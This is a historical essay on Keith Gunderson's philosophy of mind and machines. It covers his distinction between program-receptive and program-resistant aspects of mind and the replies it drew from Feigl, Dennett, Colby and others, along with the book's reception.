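Putnam's robots find their own minds puzzling because they cannot tell, just by having an experience, what is going on inside them. In his essay "Asymmetries and Mind-Body Perplexities" (1970), Gunderson looks for a similar source of puzzlement in people. According to Carpenter's *Neutral Monism Against the Qualiophiles* (2018), which discusses the essay at length, Gunderson began by observing that a physical account of the mind seems "quite convincing so long as I consider anyone except myself." A person may readily accept a physical description of any single aspect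 of himself, but he finds it hard to imagine a description of every aspect at once, because he would be the one using it, and he seems to be left out of it.

Gunderson explained this with a thought experiment in which someone can investigate his own mind only up to a certain point, perhaps because some region of his brain cannot process information about its own processing. He can investigate other people beyond that point, and what he finds there is the same kind of thing he found in himself before reaching it. He has now indirectly explained the part of himself he could not reach, but it will not seem that way to him. He will tend to identify his real self with that part, and nothing he finds in other people's heads will seem to have anything to do with it.

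Gunderson compared this with an eye, which cannot see itself seeing. It would be absurd to conclude that one's own eyes have a special property that hides them from view, since everybody else can examine them. Similarly, no sentence can contain itself as one of its parts, and explaining this requires only facts about wholes and parts, with no mysterious ingredient in sentences. Speech has the same asymmetry, because a listener has to interpret what a speaker means, while the speaker ordinarily does not have to interpret his own words.

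On this account, people do not come across themselves as one more object in the world because they are doing the looking. A purely physical investigator would have the same blind spot, so it is not evidence for dualism. It is not evidence against dualism either, and Gunderson called his conclusion "metaphysically neutral". He held that "I am identical in kind with what I find other people to be", whatever investigation shows that to be. He also asked whether physicalism might turn out to be the same doctrine as panpsychism, the view that everything has some consciousness, but set the question aside as "too crazy and deep" to consider there.

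Carpenter doubts that the account is neutral, because it treats what outsiders discover about a person as closer to the truth than what the person knows from inside, which a dualist would not grant. Carpenter also points out that speakers sometimes do have to interpret themselves, as when they wonder whether they have made a Freudian slip. Neither objection seriously weakens the limited claim that a blind spot is poor evidence for a soul.

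Carpenter's other complaint, which is more serious for anyone interested in robots, is that Gunderson concentrated on the self and gave too little attention to felt qualities, such as the hurtfulness of pain. The comparison with the eye explains why someone might search his experience and fail to find the person who is having it. But someone with toothache finds the pain easily, and a limit on how far he can investigate himself does not explain the pain he finds. The essay may therefore remove one of the attractions of dualism but leave pain as puzzling as before.

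### Feigl's postscript

The philosopher Herbert Feigl argued in 1958 that mental states are identical with brain states, and he revised the argument when he republished his essay nine years later. In the new preface to *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, Feigl (1967) thanked Gunderson for "incisive and pertinent criticism". In a footnote near the end of the postscript, he praised a forthcoming essay by Gunderson, almost certainly "Asymmetries and Mind-Body Perplexities", for its treatment of "privileged access" and "barred access", and judged it the most adequate account of the asymmetries connected with subjectivity. He did not set out or develop Gunderson's argument.

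Feigl did make a related point about words such as "I", "here" and "now". He imagined a complete map of everything in space and time, on which "I" stands for one person among many and "now" for one moment among many. Nobody could use the map without knowing which person on it he was. Feigl illustrated this with a joke about a Boy Scout who studies his map on a long hike and announces that, according to the map, "we ought to be on that mountain over yonder!" The Scout has not found his own place on the map, and adding another mountain to it would not help. The same might be said of someone who cannot find himself in a physical description of the world.

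Feigl separated the problem of selfhood from that of sentience, which concerns sensations and feelings, and said selfhood had always troubled him less. He had once asked Albert Einstein whether a perfect physical description of the universe would leave out the qualities of experience. Einstein replied that without this "internal illumination" the world would be "nothing but a pile of dirt." Feigl also imagined a Martian scientist who could explain everything people do without knowing what colours look like to them or what grief feels like.

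The Martian knows why a person with a burnt hand cries out, much as someone who reads a robot's program knows why the robot says that it is in pain. Neither explanation mentions a feeling. Feigl did not conclude that materialism was false. He expected science to replace words for feelings with physical terms that explained the same things, and denied that this would explain the feelings away. If he was right about people, the fact that a robot's program does not mention feelings is weak evidence that the robot has none, because a complete account of a human brain might not mention them either.

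### The book's conclusion

In *Mentality and Machines*, Gunderson concludes that some aspects of mind are what he calls program-receptive and others program-resistant, so a robot that solved every problem a person can might still feel nothing. Part of his case comes from the essays of 1964. He uses the discussion of Descartes and the example of the vacuum cleaner to warn against inferring a general ability from a few impressive performances. With the toe-stepping game, he argues that a machine may get the same result as a person by a quite different process.

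An engineer could try to meet both criticisms by building a robot that copes with every kind of situation and solves problems by real reasoning. To respond to this case, Gunderson needs the distinction between program-receptive and program-resistant aspects of the mind. With it, he could grant that the robot solved problems and still deny that its success was any guide to whether it felt pain. The 1970 essay makes this position easier to hold without becoming a dualist, because it explains part of why the mind seems non-physical as an effect of each person's point of view.

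The result almost reverses Descartes's division between mind and machinery. Descartes thought machinery could perform the functions of appetite and memory, but not of reason. Gunderson accepted that programs could solve problems, and thought the difficulty for machines lay in sensations, which Descartes's two tests were not designed to detect.

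## Reviews, replies and the second edition, from 1972

At least two journals reviewed the first edition. J. L. Cohen's review in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (1972) was three pages long, and Kuch's in *SIGCAS Computers and Society* (1973) was two. Indexes list the reviews but not what the reviewers thought of the book. The best evidence of how another philosopher used Gunderson's ideas comes from a debate about Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

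### Gunderson's objection to Dennett

In December 1972 Gunderson and Michael Arbib, who worked on computer models of the brain, presented papers on Dennett's book at an American Philosophical Association symposium. Dennett answered them in "Content and Consciousness: Reply to Arbib and Gunderson" (1972), which he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). The reply paraphrases and quotes Gunderson's objections.

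Dennett held that a system has a belief if its behaviour as a whole is what one would expect of a rational believer. He imagined two teams that each build a machine to recognise faces. One machine gives each face labels such as "balding" and "snub-nosed" and compares them with a master list. The other reduces every face to a standard size and checks it against stored templates. One might be electronic and the other hydraulic. If both do the job well, both can believe that they have seen a certain face before, even though their designs share no features.

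Dennett therefore rejected the theory that each mental state is identical with some physical state, although he remained a physicalist. Anyone who believes that 100 is less than 101 also believes that 100 is less than 102, and he saw no reason to expect a separate physical state for each belief. He compared looking for such states to looking for a trail of molecules along every line of longitude because a bronze plaque marks the one at Greenwich.

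Gunderson distrusted this neutrality about what beliefs are, but according to Dennett, Gunderson sympathized with the wish to preserve physicalism. This supports the narrower reading of program-resistance, as a limit on programming and not an argument for a non-physical mind.

His main complaint was that Dennett had explained only the easy cases. Dennett described this complaint using what he called Gunderson's "useful distinction", which puts recognition and theorem-proving on the program-receptive side, and pains, itches, mental images and yearnings on the program-resistant side. It is fairly plausible to treat a belief as a convenient fiction for predicting what someone will do, but much less plausible to treat a toothache that way. People are often wrong about their own beliefs, and they seldom know how they recognised a face.

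Dennett denied that he had mistaken the easy cases for the hard ones, but he conceded that crediting a system with beliefs is a long way from crediting a person with pain. He also conceded that a system with only the program-receptive features would have no inner life, however well it controlled its behaviour, and would be, in Gunderson's phrase, "never an I or a me to me."

Dennett also suspected that belief falls on the program-receptive side of Gunderson's division because it has no feel of its own, although coming to believe something may bring relief or smugness. He still thought that describing a system with beliefs and desires was the first step towards explaining pain. Gunderson's division gives no reason to expect such a description to lead to an explanation of pain.

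The exchange also connects two parts of Gunderson's work. According to Dennett, Gunderson thought the big problem lay in the "investigational asymmetries" between how people know themselves and how they know others, especially in the intimacy they feel with the program-resistant side of their minds. Gunderson's 1970 essay had used such asymmetries to explain why people seem to be missing from any physical description of the world. By 1972 he seems to have thought they were relevant to pains and sensations as well as to the elusive self.

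### Dennett's answer

Dennett proposed to explain inner life in terms of the capacity to speak. He thought that someone has an inner life if and only if they are the final authority on what is in it. To explain this authority, he distinguished two senses of awareness. In the first, people are aware of the content of the state that feeds their speech centre. In the second, they are aware of whatever is directing their behaviour. If a driver deep in conversation steers round a pothole without noticing it, the driver is aware of it only in the second sense.

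Dennett illustrated the first sense with a man called Smith, who sees someone coming. The state that controls Smith's behaviour includes, among much else, a conditional instruction to report "I see a man approaching." If Smith says so, his words are a reliable but not infallible sign of the whole state, since other states could contain the same instruction. Dennett then treated the instruction as a state in its own right and called being in it awareness in the first sense. If Smith says what he meant to say, his report cannot be wrong about this state, because what he means to say defines it. Dennett admitted that this was "a cheap trick", but thought the state was worth naming because without it there would be no standard for calling something a slip of the tongue.

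Gunderson had argued that people know their own minds in a special way. He comes to know that he supposes there are gophers in Minnesota quite differently from how he would find out that Dennett supposes so. Dennett replied that "suppose" has two meanings. If it means that the thought is going through Gunderson's head, Gunderson has perfect access to it. If it means that Gunderson believes it, he is merely better acquainted with his own behaviour than Dennett is, and might be deceiving himself.

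Dennett is right about belief, because a man who sincerely says that he trusts a ladder may discover that he does not when he refuses to climb it. But Gunderson's harder cases were pains, and a person does not learn that he has a toothache by noticing that he avoids cold drinks.

The account of Smith does not close this gap. A programmer could give a robot a state that fixes what it means to say, and a routine that corrects its slips. The robot would then be an infallible authority on what it meant to say about its hand, but whether the hand hurt would be as doubtful as before. Someone who accepts Gunderson's distinction would question Dennett's claim that such authority is enough for an inner life.

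At the end of the reply, Dennett took a more radical position. He agreed that a pain in his toe is more than an intention to tell someone about it, and more than something that disrupts his behaviour and that he knows about only indirectly. A pain would have to be as immediately accessible as the intention and also influence behaviour as the disruptive thing does, and he denied that anything could do both. He compared pain to a voice, which a singer can strain, lose and record, although no single physical thing fits all three descriptions. If nothing has the features people ascribe to pains, he concluded, "so much the worse for the ontological status of such things."

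On this view, programmers cannot produce pain as people ordinarily conceive it because nothing in a robot or a person fits that conception. That would explain program-resistance without supposing that programs leave anything out. But the view is hard to accept, since most people are surer that they have been in pain than they are of any theory about what pain must be.

### The robot with the flashing light

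Dennett returned to the subject in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), also reprinted in *Brainstorms*. There he takes up pain, the main example of a program-resistant feature, and tries to say exactly what a programmer would fail to produce.

Dennett imagined a robot that trembles, whimpers, says where it hurts and perhaps kicks back when someone kicks it. SIM ONE, a robot for training medical students, could already cough, twitch and become "anesthetized". Dennett's robot also has a light labelled "dull throb", which blinks only at the appropriate times and has all the usual effects of a dull, throbbing pain. A sceptic objects that no number of effects can turn a blinking light into a pain. Dennett thought the objection unfair at first sight, because the sceptic had already accepted titanium for legs and a typewriter for a voice.

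Dennett concluded that the sceptic had all along wanted real pain made artificially, as the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made real urea in 1828. Artificial colouring is real colouring, although artificial flowers are not real flowers. Dennett thought artificial intelligence would be genuine in the same way as artificial colouring, because intelligence consists entirely in what a system can do. He and Gunderson largely agreed about this, at least for problem solving.

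Pain was harder to classify. Dennett noted that the ordinary idea of pain is connected with death, soft flesh and moral obligation. He suggested that pain may be more like Château Latour, which has to come from a particular place and particular people to be real, than like vodka, which anyone can make from almost anything. But he called this partly a red herring, because the sceptic doubts that what happens in him when he is hurt could happen in a robot at all, whatever the robot's origins.

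Dennett then asked why a copy of the sceptic in other materials might not feel pain if an exact biochemical copy would. He could think of only two reasons. Perhaps only organic compounds can support a sufficiently sophisticated structure, or perhaps the biochemistry is itself essential to pain. He dismissed both as "highly implausible vitalistic claims". If he was right, program-resistance cannot depend on what a robot is made of. But a physicalist can accept the second reason, holding that pain depends on a particular chemical process, without believing in any special life force.

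In much of the paper, Dennett tries to draw pain as a flow chart, using the physiology of the day. Signals from an injury pass through a gate in the spinal cord, where one group of nerve fibres can damp the signals of another. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall had proposed this gate, which would explain why rubbing a bruise helps. Beyond it, an evolutionarily older path through the brain makes the pain unpleasant, while a newer one identifies it and locates it in the body. Dennett added boxes for attention, belief and desire. He had found, while having dental work without novocaine, that studying a pain closely could stop it hurting.

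The chart shows that "pain" covers several things, many of which a program could reproduce, such as locating an injury, interrupting thought and creating a wish for relief. This is an improvement on the robot with one sensor and one line of speech. It also narrows the dispute, because someone who accepted the whole chart could still ask whether a robot that ran it would find anything unpleasant. Gunderson's distinction would then apply only to the unpleasantness.

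### Moor and Colby

PhilArchive lists 82 works that cite Gunderson's book. One is "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978) by James Moor, who had already answered "The Imitation Game" in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* credits the 1978 paper with the view that software and hardware are not two different kinds of thing. That view would make it harder to defend a deep distinction between programming a robot and building one, but the citation does not show that Moor was criticising Gunderson on this point.

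Another is "Modeling a Paranoid Mind" (1981) by Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wrote a program that answered typed questions as a paranoid patient might. In 1972 Colby and three colleagues published Turing-style tests of the program. It is a good case for Gunderson's distinction because paranoia involves fear as well as odd reasoning, and a simulated patient might reproduce everything a frightened person says without being afraid.

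Gunderson responded to Colby. The front matter of *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* for December 1981 lists him and Moor among the commentators on Colby's article. Gunderson's commentary cites *Content and Consciousness* and Dennett's 1972 reply to him.

It is less certain that Colby himself used *Mentality and Machines*. The journal combined the references from the article and the commentaries in one list. PhilArchive counts Colby's article as citing Dennett's reply, though only Gunderson's commentary cited it. The entry for *Mentality and Machines* may also come from a commentary.

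### The second edition

Gunderson withdrew none of the essays when the book was reissued in 1985. According to the publisher's description, Gunderson's postscript reflects further on the book's themes and discusses recent work by philosophers and computer scientists. The publisher mentions no change of mind but would be unlikely to advertise one, so Gunderson may have conceded points that the description omits.

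The bibliography grew from four pages to seven in Gunderson's second edition. Much had been published since the first, including Dennett's paper on pain and Block's on a machine that replies from stored conversations.

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) had also extended the argument about what resists programming well beyond pain to understanding, the kind of ability that Gunderson had been more willing to grant to machines. Searle imagined a man who follows written rules for answering Chinese questions without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

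Yaron Shavit reviewed the new edition in 1990. The Bibliography of Pragmatics, an index of research on language use, lists the review under Gunderson's book but does not give Shavit's verdict.

### Which parts lasted

"The Imitation Game" has the clearest record of reprinting. Alan Ross Anderson reprinted it beside Turing's article in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber included it in a 2004 anthology on the Turing test. Shieber's selection begins with Descartes and La Mettrie, as Gunderson's other 1964 essay did, and continues with Turing and the early replies to him. It also contains Block's paper and the exchange between Moor and Stalker, so readers can follow the objection about inner workings from Gunderson's rock box to these later papers.

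The later chapters have not been reprinted as widely as the reply to Turing, which is short and self-contained and so an obvious choice for an anthology about Turing. Reprinting is a poor measure of the later chapters' influence, though, because a distinction can spread without the chapter it came from. Gunderson's distinction between "program-receptive" and "program-resistant" spread this way at least once. Dennett introduced the terms in his reply as Gunderson's, and within a few pages he was using them as his own.
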